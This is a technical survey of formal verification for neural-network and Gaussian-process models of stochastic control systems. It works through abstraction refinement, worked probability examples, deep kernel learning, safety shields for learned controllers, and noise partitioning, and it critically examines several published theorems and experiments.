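Splitting a region reduces the two things that widen its transition intervals, the region's size and the relaxation error, but every split adds a state to the model. Adams and colleagues therefore start with a coarse grid, compute a strategy and its bounds, split a fixed number of regions, and repeat. After a split, only the intervals for transitions into or out of the two halves need recomputing. With 10,000 regions and seven actions, that is about 280,000 intervals, compared with 700 million for the whole model.

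### Which region to split

The method splits the regions with the highest scores. The score of a region q is

θ(q) = (p̂(q) − p̌(q)) × Σ over a and q' of (P̂(q', a, q) − P̌(q', a, q)).

The first factor is the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of meeting the goal from q. The second adds up the widths of the intervals for moving into q, from every region and under every action. A region with a gap of 0.5 and incoming widths that add up to 2 scores 1.0, well ahead of one with a gap of 0.9 and widths that add up to 0.3. Goals and obstacles have no gap, so they score 0 and the method never splits them. (Adams and colleagues print the gap as p̌ − p̂. With that sign no score could be positive, and the method would begin with the regions that least need splitting.)

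The incoming widths roughly measure how far the uncertainty about q spreads to other regions. But if many regions move into q with a probability that is high and almost exactly known, the incoming widths are small and so is the score, even though nearly all the uncertainty about q carries over to those regions.

Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*, use a score that covers this case. From every undecided region, their algorithm follows the possible paths through the best-case version of the model. At each state along a path, it increases the score by the path's probability times the gap at that state. They tested it on a two-dimensional system with two stable resting points, and stopped when undecided regions filled less than 13 per cent of the space. That took 12 rounds, 3,531 states and just under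 two hours. Their older method, which split every undecided region in every round, still had 21 per cent undecided after almost three hours.

### Which side to cut

A split cuts the box in two across one coordinate. Adams and colleagues want the cut that leaves the smallest convex hulls, and they estimate it from the linear bounds Ax + a and Bx + b. They apply both bounds to each edge of the box, divide the new length by the old one, and cut the coordinate whose edge stretches most under any action. Since the edges are parallel to the axes, the stretch along coordinate j is the length of column j of A or B.

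For the worked network on the unit square, A has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.75), and B has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). For each coordinate, the longer of its two columns in A and B has length 0.90, so the rule allows splitting either coordinate.

The stretch is a ratio, so it does not depend on the length of the side. For the linear system (0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.5x₂), the columns have lengths 0.40 and 0.51 on every region, however small. The rule would therefore always cut x₂, and the regions would become ever thinner strips whose bounds stop improving. A network's slopes change from region to region, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Dutreix and Coogan cut the longest side, which avoids the problem but does not account for the dynamics. Comparing the lengths of the edges after stretching, without dividing by the old lengths, would account for both side length and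 dynamics.

### The worked example, cut in half

Suppose we cut the unit square at x₁ = 0.5. On the left half, x₁ − x₂ runs from −1 to 0.5 instead of from −1 to 1, so the upper line for h₁ falls from (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 to (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/3. The new bounds on the outputs are

0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ f₁ ≤ 0.667x₁ + 0.333x₂ + 0.167,

0.333x₁ + 0.667x₂ − 0.167 ≤ f₂ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The largest error in each output falls from 0.25 to 0.167. On the right half, x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.5 to 1, and the largest error is again 0.167. The table gives the lower bound on the probability of landing in [0, 1] × [0, 1], with the same noise as before.

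| Starting region | Bounding box | From the box | From the hull | From the true image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | [0, 1.25] × [−0.25, 1] | 0.091 | 0.144 | 0.228 |
| Left half | [0, 0.833] × [−0.167, 0.75] | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Right half | [0.5, 1.167] × [−0.083, 1] | 0.151 | 0.172 | 0.228 |

The last column does not change, because each half still contains an input that the network maps to a corner of the triangle. So all the improvement for this target comes from tighter enclosures. The box's bound is also closer to the hull's than it was before the split, and on the left half the two bounds are equal.

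For the target to the right, [1, 2] × [0, 1], a smaller starting region gives a narrower interval even with exact images. The exact interval is [0.011, 0.326] from the whole square, [0.011, 0.189] from the left half, and [0.075, 0.326] from the right half. The interval from the whole square is wider because it has to cover starting points in both halves.

### Whether the error always falls

Adams and colleagues state that the gap between p̌ and p̂ decreases monotonically as the grid becomes finer, and that the strategy is therefore optimal for an infinitely fine grid. The optimality claim holds under reasonable conditions, but the claim of monotonic decrease is too strong. Dutreix and Coogan point out that the undecided volume can grow from one round to the next, because the upper bounds for moving into the two halves of a split region can add up to more than the upper bound for moving into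 the whole region.

The worked example has this property. If another region, not split in this round, has the enclosure [0, 1.25] × [−0.25, 1], its interval for moving into the unit square is [0.091, 0.466]. After the square is split into two halves, their lower bounds add up to 0.059 and their upper bounds to 0.523. The sums are looser because the worst outputs for the left and right halves are at opposite ends of the box, and the adversary may now assume both at once. If the split did not tighten the halves' own bounds, the unsplit region would end up with a wider gap than before.

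For a system without a choice of actions, a verifier can keep the best bounds from all rounds, since each round's bounds are sound. When the system does have a choice of actions, the bounds apply only to a particular strategy, so a verifier that keeps bounds from an earlier round must also keep that round's strategy.

The gap still vanishes in the limit. Let W be the largest total width of the intervals out of any region under any action. Two feasible distributions can differ in at most W/2 of their probability, so each step adds at most W/2 to the gap, which is at most kW/2 after k steps. Suppose the system has one dimension, the enclosures have length at most d and the noise has standard deviation σ. If the intervals are exact for the enclosures, W is at most about 0.8d/σ, no matter how many target regions there are. The gap is then at most 0.4kd/σ. This bound is proportional to d, and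 it equals 0.16 when σ = 0.5, k = 20 and d = 0.01. The older estimate by Lahijanian and colleagues grows with the number of successors, so it can't be used to prove that the gap vanishes.

The argument requires every enclosure to shrink, which happens when all sides of all regions shrink and the network is continuous. It therefore covers uniform grids but not a rule that might keep cutting the same side. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (2023) also studies the limit. Its completeness analysis concerns whether a finite model is enough to find a controller when a sufficiently robust controller exists.

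### Three systems

Adams and colleagues tested the whole method on networks trained on data from three nonlinear systems, using a laptop processor and 16 GB of memory. The last column of the table shows how many pieces per side a uniform grid with the same number of regions would have.

| System | Actions | Hidden layers | Final states | Time | Pieces per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 4 | 3 of 20 neurons | 1,500 | 65 seconds | 39 |
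| Car, three-dimensional | 7 | 4 of 50 neurons | 10,000 | 36 minutes | 22 |
| Five-dimensional | 3 | 5 of 100 neurons | 15,000 | 2 hours | 7 |

The car study is a simple overtaking problem. The state is the car's heading and its position on a road 10 units long and 2 wide, and each action selects a feedback controller that steers towards a particular heading. The car has to reach a destination without hitting a stationary obstacle. Refinement left regions large where the outcome was already clear and concentrated on critical places such as the corners of the obstacle. The final model had about a fifth as many states as a uniform grid at its finest resolution, and so about one twenty-fifth as many transition intervals. The paper's wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the 10,000 states it reports are those of the refined model or the uniform grid.

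The car study's maps color a region green if it certainly meets the 0.95 threshold and red if it certainly misses it. A red region is not necessarily dangerous, since a success probability of 0.94 would make it red.

Red also means only that the current strategy fails the threshold, and some red regions turned green during refinement. In a coarse model, the lower bounds can be so close to zero that all actions look equally bad, and the method may then pick a poor one. The upper bound correctly shows that this choice fails, but a finer model can reveal a better action. Proving that no strategy passes would require maximising the upper bound over all strategies.

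Adams and colleagues don't report what share of the regions stayed undecided in any of the three studies. For the car, they show the colours at the start, midway and at the end, and for the other two systems they show maps of the lower bound. The maps show that the guarantees are informative, but not how much of the space they cover. Even an exact percentage would depend on the threshold. Dutreix and Coogan note that a model with small errors can leave many regions undecided, and one with large errors can leave few, depending on the threshold.

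The two-dimensional study tested a more complex task, in which the system had to avoid the obstacles and visit two destinations in either order. The system and the task come from an earlier study of partly known systems. Adams and colleagues report that their bounds are similar to the earlier ones, even though they assumed noisier data.

The five-dimensional study mainly tested how well the method scales. Building the interval models took one and a half of the two hours. The resulting map has large areas where the strategy almost always succeeds and others where it almost never does.

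However, the parameters listed for this study cannot all be right. Three of the five coordinates have to stay between −0.4 and 0.4, and the listed noise variance is 0.05 (a standard deviation of about 0.22). Even if the network's output is in the middle of this range, all three coordinates stay within it with a probability of only 0.795. From any starting point outside the destination, the system must take at least one such step without leaving the range, so no strategy could succeed with a probability above 0.795. That is hard to reconcile with "almost always". If 0.05 is instead the standard deviation, the limits are eight standard deviations from the middle and the contradiction disappears.

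Resolution falls quickly with dimension, as the last column of the table shows. A uniform five-dimensional grid with ten times as many states as the two-dimensional model would have only seven pieces per side. Halving every side multiplies the number of regions by 4 in two dimensions, 8 in three and 32 in five, and it multiplies the number of transition intervals by 16, 64 and 1,024. Selective splitting postpones this growth but can't prevent it when the difficult part of the space is five-dimensional. In 2023, Reed and colleagues studied these systems again, using models that also learn to estimate their uncertainty.

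### A cart with a pendulum

ten Voorde (2024), in *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, applied the method to a standard problem in control engineering. A cart on a short rail has to keep a pole balanced upright. The state has four coordinates: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. The thesis, from TU Delft, where two of the 2022 paper's three authors worked, uses simulations based on a real cart in a laboratory. It uses the software that Adams wrote for the method, with a fixed grid of 16 × 16 × 10 × 10, or 25,600 regions.

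Three controllers balance the pole, and two of them also push the cart to the left or to the right. For each controller, a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons learned to predict the state 0.1 seconds later. The noise in the model represents the network's prediction errors.

The first experiment used only the controller that doesn't push. The aim was to find the states from which the system reaches a target region within 20 steps without leaving the allowed range. To check the results, ten Voorde simulated 2,048 starting points in each region of a two-dimensional slice in which the cart and pole start almost at rest. The simulated success probability was 1 or close to it in a large part of the slice, but the method certified no region in the slice at the 0.95 threshold. It correctly identified many regions with large pole angles as failures.

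The second experiment let the method choose among all three controllers. Building the model took 76.7 minutes and computing the strategy another 12.5. Again the method certified nothing in the slice, but this time the strategy also performed poorly in simulation, with a success probability of at most 0.38 in the slice. It switched between pushing left and pushing right with no visible pattern, and the simulated paths were erratic. One likely explanation, which also applies to the early rounds of the car study, is that nearly all the lower bounds were zero, so the method had no basis for choosing one action over another.

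ten Voorde attributes the wide bounds in part to CROWN, whose boxes fitted the predicted speeds well but were loose for the position and the angle. The size of the regions relative to the noise is probably at least as important. In the first experiment, the noise in the cart's position had a standard deviation of 0.0014 metres, while each region was 0.0625 metres long. In the four coordinates, the regions were between 27 and 69 standard deviations wide. With so little noise, the next state is almost certain to land in the same region as the network's output. If the enclosure touches several regions, each of them gets an interval close to [0, 1], and the adversary can choose freely among them at every step.

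Computing the images exactly would not have solved this problem. The speeds in one region differ by up to 0.45 metres per second, which changes the position by up to about 0.045 metres in a tenth of a second. Added to the region's own length, this makes the image roughly 0.11 metres long, too long to fit into one region. In the two-dimensional study of 2022, by contrast, a uniform grid of the same size would have regions about 0.1 wide, well below the noise's standard deviation of 0.45.

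A much finer uniform grid was impractical. Halving every side of each region would give 409,600 regions and 256 times as many transition intervals. At the speed of the second experiment, computing them would take about 12 days instead of 70 minutes. A grid with regions one standard deviation wide would have about 90 billion regions. Refining the grid near the target might have helped, but the thesis did not include this. Mathiesen and colleagues later used a cartpole to test a finite model with tighter bounds.

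The network was an adequate substitute for the simulated cart for the guarantees the method did give. In both experiments, simulations of the network and of the original equations led to almost the same classification of the slice. But the method certified no region of the slice as safe, so the experiments could only test how well its negative results carry over to the cart.

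## Networks that report their own uncertainty, 2023 to 2024

The 2022 guarantees cover the network but not the system it imitates. If a network trained on a car's data mispredicts the next position by half a metre on some part of the road, the transition intervals there are narrow but in the wrong place. Ten Voorde treated prediction errors as noise, but noise with one fixed variance can't represent a model that is accurate where data are plentiful and poor elsewhere. Reed and colleagues call the formal measurement of a network's learning error an open problem. They get around it by combining the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction.

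### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite list of inputs, the function's values have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a formula called the kernel gives the covariance between any two of them. The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x') = s exp(−|x − x'|² / (2l²)),

where s sets the scale of the outputs and l the distance over which they stay correlated. Before any data arrive, this distribution is the prior. Conditioning it on observed inputs x₁, …, x_N and outputs Y gives the posterior, which is again Gaussian at every input x. With a prior mean of zero, its mean and variance are

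m(x) = kₓ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ Y,

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓᵀ.

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the data inputs, kₓ is the row of kernel values between x and each data input, and σ² is the variance of the observation noise.

Suppose s = l = 1, σ² = 0.01, and the only observation is an output of 1 at input 0. The posterior is then:

| Input | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
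| 1 | 0.600 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 0.134 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 1.000 |

The model returns to its prior far from the data. Its variance depends on where the data are, not on the observed outputs Y. The model can therefore make wrong predictions with low variance if its kernel describes the system poorly.

The time needed to compute the inverse grows with the cube of the number of data points. In high dimensions, a kernel that correlates only nearby inputs also needs a great many points before the variance becomes small.

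### Putting a network inside the kernel

Deep kernel learning first passes each input through a network g and then compares the outputs, known as features:

k_deep(x, x') = k(g(x), g(x')).

An observation at one state can now inform the prediction at a distant state if the network gives the two states similar features. If a network mapped the input 5 to the feature 0 in the example, the posterior variance there would be 0.010, although the nearest observation is five units away. This helps when the system behaves similarly at both inputs. Reed and colleagues illustrate it with a two-dimensional function made of a sine and a cosine. Given 100 data points, the plain Gaussian process only linked nearby inputs, while the deep kernel, whose network was trained on 1,000 points, captured the oscillation and gave more accurate and less uncertain predictions.

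They first train the network as an ordinary predictor of the next state, then freeze it and fit the kernel's few remaining parameters. The network can therefore learn from all the data while the posterior uses only a small part. For the three-dimensional car, they used 10,000 points per action for the network and 400 for the posterior, so the cubic step needs about 15,000 times less computation than it would with all the points.

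The network has one output per state coordinate. One version of the model gives every coordinate's kernel all of these outputs as features, and the other gives each kernel only the output for its own coordinate. Reed and colleagues compared both with a plain Gaussian process and with a hybrid, in which a network makes the prediction and a Gaussian process models the network's error. The table shows the largest error of the predicted mean over 100,000 test points, and the largest uncertainty (the square root of the summed variances), for one action of each system.

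| Model | Car: error | Car: uncertainty | 5-D: error | 5-D: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian process | 1.85 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Network plus error model | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Deep kernel, all features | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Deep kernel, one feature | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The hybrid predicts well but stays almost as uncertain as the plain process, because its kernel still compares raw states. In two dimensions it had the smallest error of the four, 0.06 compared with 0.17 for the one-feature deep kernel, so deep kernels are more accurate only in the larger systems.

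### From features to transition intervals

For each region and action, the method needs the range of the posterior mean and variance over all states in the region. CROWN-style linear relaxation encloses the network's features in a box. Reed and colleagues then bound the mean and variance over that box using results from *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021).

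The mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, Σ tᵢ k(z, zᵢ), where z is the feature vector, the zᵢ are the features of the data and the weights tᵢ are fixed after training. Each kernel value is a decaying exponential of the squared distance between z and zᵢ. The exponential is convex, so a tangent bounds it from below and a chord bounds it from above. As in backward substitution, the sign of tᵢ determines which line to use. The resulting bound on the mean is a constant plus a weighted sum of squared distances. It contains no products of different coordinates, so it can be minimised or maximised over a box one coordinate at a time.

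The largest variance is easier to bound than the smallest. The variance equals a constant minus a convex quadratic function of the kernel values, so finding the largest variance means minimising a convex function. Replacing the exponentials with the same linear bounds turns this into a standard quadratic program. Finding the smallest variance means maximising the convex function, which is NP-hard, so Patanè and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound instead. They rotate the variables so that the quadratic becomes a sum of separate squares, replace each square with a chord above it, and solve the resulting linear program. Both bounds converge to the exact values as the box shrinks.

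With the single observation from before, the mean ranges from 0.134 to 0.600 and the variance from 0.636 to 0.982 over a region whose features run from 1 to 2. These ranges are exact because both quantities depend only on the distance from that observation.

The next state is Gaussian, with mean m(x) and variance equal to the posterior variance plus the process noise variance. The model treats the coordinates as independent, so the product formula and the bounding-box rule of 2022 still apply, and only the choice of variance is new. In each coordinate, Theorem 1 of Reed and colleagues evaluates the probability at the smallest and largest variance in the range, and uses the lower value for P̌ and the higher for P̂. Both bounds together take 4n evaluations in n dimensions.

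### A peak between the two variances

The rule is correct for the lower bound but not for the upper bound. Suppose the mean lies outside the target interval, at distance d₁ from its nearer edge and d₂ from its farther edge. A Gaussian with very small variance has almost no probability mass in the interval, and one with very large variance has most of its mass outside it, so the probability of the interval peaks at a variance in between.

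To find it, write the probability as a function of the variance v,

P(v) = Φ(d₂/√v) − Φ(d₁/√v),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Setting the derivative to zero gives

d₁ exp(−d₁²/(2v)) = d₂ exp(−d₂²/(2v)),

and taking logarithms gives the peak at

v* = (d₂² − d₁²) / (2 ln(d₂/d₁)).

P rises with the variance up to v* and falls after it, so its minimum over a range of variances is always at one end, which justifies the lower bound. The maximum is at an end only if v* lies outside the range.

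For the target [1, 2] and a mean of 0, d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 2, so the peak is at v* = 3/(2 ln 2), or about 2.16.

| Range of variances | Larger value at the two ends | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 16 | 0.0928 | 0.1613 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.1499 | 0.1613 |
| 2 to 2.4 | 0.1611 | 0.1613 |

In the first row, a state with a variance near 2.16 moves into the target with a probability of 0.161, but the supposed upper bound is 0.093. If the target were an obstacle, this bound would prevent the adversary from assuming the true risk, and the computed guarantee could be too high. The error multiplies across coordinates, so two coordinates like the one in the first row give 0.0086 instead of 0.026. A sound upper bound cannot shrink when the range of variances widens, so the shrinking bound in the table is a warning sign. It means that a looser analysis of the variance makes the bound look tighter.

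Some upper bounds are unaffected. If some possible mean lies inside the target in a given coordinate, the smallest variance gives the maximum in that coordinate, as the theorem assumes. This condition normally holds for the probability of staying in the safe set, because the set is so large.

The rule can be fixed by evaluating P at v* when v* lies in the range, and otherwise at the endpoint closer to v*. This takes no more evaluations than the faulty rule. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues had already published the corrected rule, with the formula for the peak, in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019), and Laurenti is an author of both papers. But Theorem 1 is the same in the September 2023 preprint, the December 2023 journal version and the March 2024 preprint. The printed proof works out only the minimum, with a note that the maximum follows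 similarly.

If the software uses the printed formula, some of the experimental upper bounds are too low. The error is probably small, because the variance changes little across a small region, as in the last row of the table. It would be largest on coarse grids and at the edge of the data, where the variance rises steeply.

### The experiments

The three test systems come from the 2022 study, but the method now uses only data from them. The car's task is again the overtaking problem with the 0.95 threshold. Each model started with 20,482 states and went through two rounds of refinement. The percentages are shares of the state space.

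| Model | Minutes, first abstraction | Undecided at first | Certified after refinement | Undecided after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian process | 4,876 | 41.5% | 36.7% | 19.9% |
| Deep kernel, all features | 489 | 45.1% | 38.1% | 22.9% |
| Deep kernel, one feature | 434 | 43.5% | 42.7% | 13.3% |

The one-feature model was eleven times faster than the plain process and ended with the smallest undecided share. It took 433.6 minutes, including 418.8 for the linear relaxation of the networks (about 0.18 seconds per region and action) and 8.8 for the bounds on mean and variance. Those bounds took 4,866 minutes for the plain process. The hybrid model produced no strategy, and after more than 5,000 minutes it had bounds for only three of the seven actions.

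Before refinement, both deep kernels left more of the space undecided than the plain Gaussian process did, even though their uncertainty was smaller. Reed and colleagues identify the linear relaxation as the main source of looseness in their mean and variance bounds. Splitting regions reduces this looseness.

Refinement took only 17 minutes because the method reuses the linear bounds. Bounds that hold on a whole region also hold on each half, so one can evaluate the old functions on the smaller box without running CROWN again, though the result is less tight. In the worked network, the old bounds on the left half of the unit square give the enclosure [0, 0.875] × [−0.25, 0.75]. The lower bound on the probability of landing in the unit square then rises from 0.091 to 0.144, whereas new bounds would raise it to 0.172. Since relaxation takes nearly all of the time, reusing the bounds is sensible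 for a few rounds, but a long refinement would eventually have to recompute them.

In two dimensions, the deep kernel with all features certified 73.5 per cent of the space after refinement and left 0.07 per cent undecided. The five-dimensional system was much harder. The first abstraction of 21,171 regions left 67.0 per cent undecided. Two refinements reduced this to 39.5 per cent, with 44.4 per cent certified, and the whole computation took 344 minutes. Reed and colleagues ran only the one-feature model on this system because the plain process could not scale to five dimensions.

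They also simulated the true systems 1,000 times from several regions. In one region of the car's space, the bounds were 0.38 and 1, and every run succeeded. In a five-dimensional region with bounds of 0 and 0.683, every run failed. These results are consistent with the bounds, but intervals this wide are hard to contradict. A sharper test would use regions where the two bounds are close together and well away from 0 and 1.

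### Whether the true system fits the prior

The guarantee now applies to the real system, but it assumes that each coordinate of the true dynamics is a random sample from the Gaussian process prior. Reed and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that a squared exponential kernel can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. That property concerns what the model could fit with enough data, and it does not make the variance correct for a particular function and a few hundred data points.

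A deep kernel makes the assumption stronger. If two states have the same feature, the prior gives their true outputs a correlation of exactly 1 and the same variance, so the outputs must be equal. In the one-feature model, each coordinate's feature is the network's own prediction of that coordinate, up to scale. The model therefore assumes that if the network predicts the same next heading for two states, the car's true next headings, before noise, are also the same. It can correct a network that always predicts 10 per cent too much, but it cannot represent an error that differs between two states with equal predictions. This restriction helps explain the low variance and the fast bounds. The prior also depends on the evidence, because the posterior reuses data on which the network was trained.

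This kind of failure occurred in the two-dimensional system. For one of the four actions, only 21 per cent of the one-feature model's predictions had the true value within two standard deviations, compared with about 95 per cent for a correct Gaussian model. Adding a layer to the network or changing the training settings raised the share above 95 per cent. The preprint gives these figures, but the journal version only warns that a badly formed prior can underestimate uncertainty. The problem is general. In *The promises and pitfalls of deep kernel learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) found that deep kernels can overfit even on a toy problem, despite a training objective that many expected to prevent it.

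Reed and colleagues could detect the failure because they knew the true equations. With a real car, one would have to compare the predictions with recorded data not used in training. This check is useful but statistical, and it provides little evidence about regions with few recordings. If a model with 21 per cent coverage went unnoticed, the final probabilities would be meaningless even if every later step were carried out correctly.

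Even with a well-chosen prior, the interval model draws a new model error at each step. The true dynamics are one fixed function, so the error persists from step to step. Suppose that every negative position leads to the same unknown next position c, that c has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 given the data, and that process noise is negligible. The goal is to reach a positive position. The kernel gives a probability of 0.5 per step, so the interval model puts the probability of success within ten steps at 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 0.999. The correct probability is 0.5, because the system succeeds at the first step if c is positive and never succeeds if c is negative.

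This example contradicts the correctness theorem of Reed and colleagues, under which the probability of success, given the data, lies between the model's two bounds. Their proof averages over the unknown function separately at each step and then applies the theorem for known dynamics. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2019) had pointed out that this turns uncertainty about a fixed model into process noise. In *The Past Does Matter*, Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) say that earlier work on predicted trajectories incorrectly assumed independence. The error matters a great deal unless the posterior variance is small compared with the process noise.

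One way to avoid both problems is to do without a prior. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, assume only a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the next state can change as the current state changes. If the constant is 2 and a recorded transition started 0.1 away from some state, then a transition from that state under the same noise would have ended within 0.2 of the recorded result. Counting how many of the resulting sets fall inside a target region, and how many touch it, gives an interval for the transition probability with a known statistical confidence. The final guarantee is that, with a confidence of, say, 99 per cent over the random choice of data, the strategy succeeds with at least the stated probability. The confidence applies to the model as a whole, so a persistent error is no longer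 mistaken for noise. The Lipschitz constant still has to be valid, but it is much easier to state and challenge than a trained kernel.

### Shields for learned controllers

A shield is a program that checks each action a controller proposes and replaces any that could be unsafe. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, build shields from deep kernel models for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The same data can be used to train both the controller and the deep kernel model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) is a later example of research on such shields.

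For every state of the interval model, the method computes the highest probability of ever violating the safety rule. The maximum is over the adversary's choices and the actions, because the shield can't predict what the controller will do. The method then removes every action whose risk reaches a threshold p and repeats the computation with the remaining actions until nothing changes. If no action in a state is safe enough, it keeps the least risky one and marks the state as unverified.

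Reed and Lahijanian state that this leaves the maximal set of safe policies, but such a set may not exist. Let p = 0.05. Suppose state A has a harmless action and one with an immediate risk of 0.03, and both lead to state B, which has a harmless action and one with a risk of 0.04. Taking both risky actions gives a total risk of 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.04 = 0.069, which exceeds p, so a shield has to forbid one of them. The algorithm removes the risky action in A, which also rules out the policy of taking that action and then the harmless one in B, even though its total risk is only 0.03. The shield is still safe, but it is more restrictive than the theorem implies.

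The 2024 paper also changes the assumption about the dynamics. The true function is now fixed, and its norm in the function space that belongs to the kernel, roughly a measure of its size and roughness, is at most a known number B. The noise is bounded, since Gaussian noise would make safety over unlimited time impossible. The error of the posterior mean at x is then at most

s(x) √(B² − γ) + √(½ λₓ ln(2/δ))

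with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where γ is a correction computed from the data and λₓ grows with the limit on the noise. With a deep kernel, the function space still contains only functions of the features, so a network that merges states that should differ remains a problem.

With the printed formulas, the exact worst-case risk over an unlimited horizon is 1, however small δ is. Every upper bound on a transition probability includes at least 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ for the case where the error bound fails, and the adversary can send this much probability to an unsafe state at every step. With n = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the risk passes 0.05 after about 26,000 steps. An algorithm that stops when its values change by less than a set tolerance may stop too early to show this. The problem can be fixed by replacing the second term with the largest effect that the bounded noise could have on the prediction,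 which is the noise limit times the sum of the absolute weights that the posterior mean gives to the data. The error bound then holds with certainty, so δ is no longer needed.

In the two-dimensional tests, building the abstraction took about 16 minutes, and computing the shields then took less than a second. In one task, a robot had to alternate between a reward zone in a wet area and a charging station. It could not enter the station until it had visited a drying area or waited three steps. Each test used a million random starting points, with 1,000 steps from each. No shielded run broke its safety rule, and the robot could still go back and forth between the reward zone and the charging station.

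The larger test used an Earth-observing satellite with six state variables, including battery charge and reaction wheel speed, and 35 actions. The data came from Basilisk, a simulator approved for flight use. Building the model of 51,450 states took 17 hours, and building the shield took another five minutes. For the rule "remain safe for the next two steps", the method verified 59.6 per cent of the states, while in 20.4 per cent it could not show that any action was safe. Reed and Lahijanian then simulated 1,000 satellites that chose actions at random for ten orbits. All of them survived with the shield, whereas all failed early without it, mostly from loss of power.

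The shield's guarantee bounds the risk over only two one-minute steps, while those ten low orbits take about 15 hours. A risk of 0.05 every two minutes, the most the shield allows, would make failure almost certain over that time. When Reed and Lahijanian asked for safety at all times, the algorithm found no safe action in any state. They suspect the cause is the choice of state variables, since the normalised wheel speed leaves out the direction of rotation. The δ in the intervals could also produce this result on its own.

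## Noise that passes through the network, 2023 to 2026

The 2022 probability formula works only for Gaussian noise that enters after the network has computed its output. Many systems have other kinds of noise. An error in a sensor reading passes through the network, which can turn a Gaussian into a distribution that has no formula. Random friction can multiply a speed instead of adding to it. Additive noise is also a problem if its distribution has two peaks, because the rules about the nearest and farthest points assume that the probability of hitting a target falls steadily as the mean moves away.

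A more general model is

x' = f(x, w),

where w is a fresh draw from a known distribution at every step, and f may be a network with both x and w as inputs. As before, each action selects its own f.

### Dividing the noise into cells

Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning*, divide the noise as well as the states. They cut the set of possible noise values into finitely many cells that do not overlap, and compute the probability P(c) that w falls in each cell c. A region q and a cell c together have the image

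R(q, c) = all values f(x, w) with x in q and w in c.

The bounds on the probability of moving from q to q' are then two sums:

P̌(q, q') = Σ P(c) over the cells c for which R(q, c) lies wholly inside q',

P̂(q, q') = Σ P(c) over the cells c for which R(q, c) touches q'.

To prove both bounds, take any x in q and split the probability of landing in q' according to the cell that contains the noise:

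T(q' | x) = Σ over c of Pr(w in c and f(x, w) in q').

Each term lies between 0 and P(c). If R(q, c) lies inside q', every noise value in c sends x into q', so the term equals P(c). If R(q, c) does not intersect q', no noise value in c does, and the term is 0. The total is therefore at least the first sum and at most the second. Neither sum depends on x, so the bounds hold for every x in the region.

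An enclosure can replace the exact image. Because the enclosure contains the image, it may fit inside the target for fewer cells and intersect it for more, which can only lower the lower bound and raise the upper bound. For a network, q and c together form a box of inputs, and CROWN's linear bounds on that box give the enclosure. If the target is a box, a convex hull fits inside it exactly when the hull's bounding box does. Using the hull instead of its bounding box can therefore improve only the upper bound, but Adams and colleagues used the hull only for lower bounds.

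### An example with five cells

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, work through a linear system with a single action:

x₁' = 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.25,

x₂' = 0.5x₂ + 0.7 + 2.4w,

where w is uniform between −1 and 1. They cut this range into five cells of width 0.4, from c₁ = [−1, −0.6] to c₅ = [0.6, 1]. Each cell has probability 0.4/2 = 1/5. The noise affects only the second coordinate, and moving from one cell to the next shifts the image by 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96.

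The state space has six regions, s₁ to s₆, and the system starts in s₁. For each i from 1 to 5, the image for cᵢ lies partly in sᵢ and partly in sᵢ₊₁.

| Target | Cells whose image touches it | Cells whose image lies inside it | Transition interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | c₁ | none | [0, 1/5] |
| s₂ | c₁, c₂ | none | [0, 2/5] |
| s₃ | c₂, c₃ | none | [0, 2/5] |
| s₄ | c₃, c₄ | none | [0, 2/5] |
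| s₅ | c₄, c₅ | none | [0, 2/5] |
| s₆ | c₅ | none | [0, 1/5] |

All the lower bounds are zero because every image crosses a border between cells. Gracia and Lahijanian build multi-interval and set-valued models on the same cells, and these models keep more of the information in the images.

### How tight the sums can be

Finer noise cells tighten the lower and upper sums, but a gap can remain between them. In the limit, the lower sum is the probability that the noise sends the whole region into the target, and the upper sum is the probability that it sends at least one point of the region there. The exact minimum and maximum are probabilities for single starting points, so they can lie strictly between these limits.

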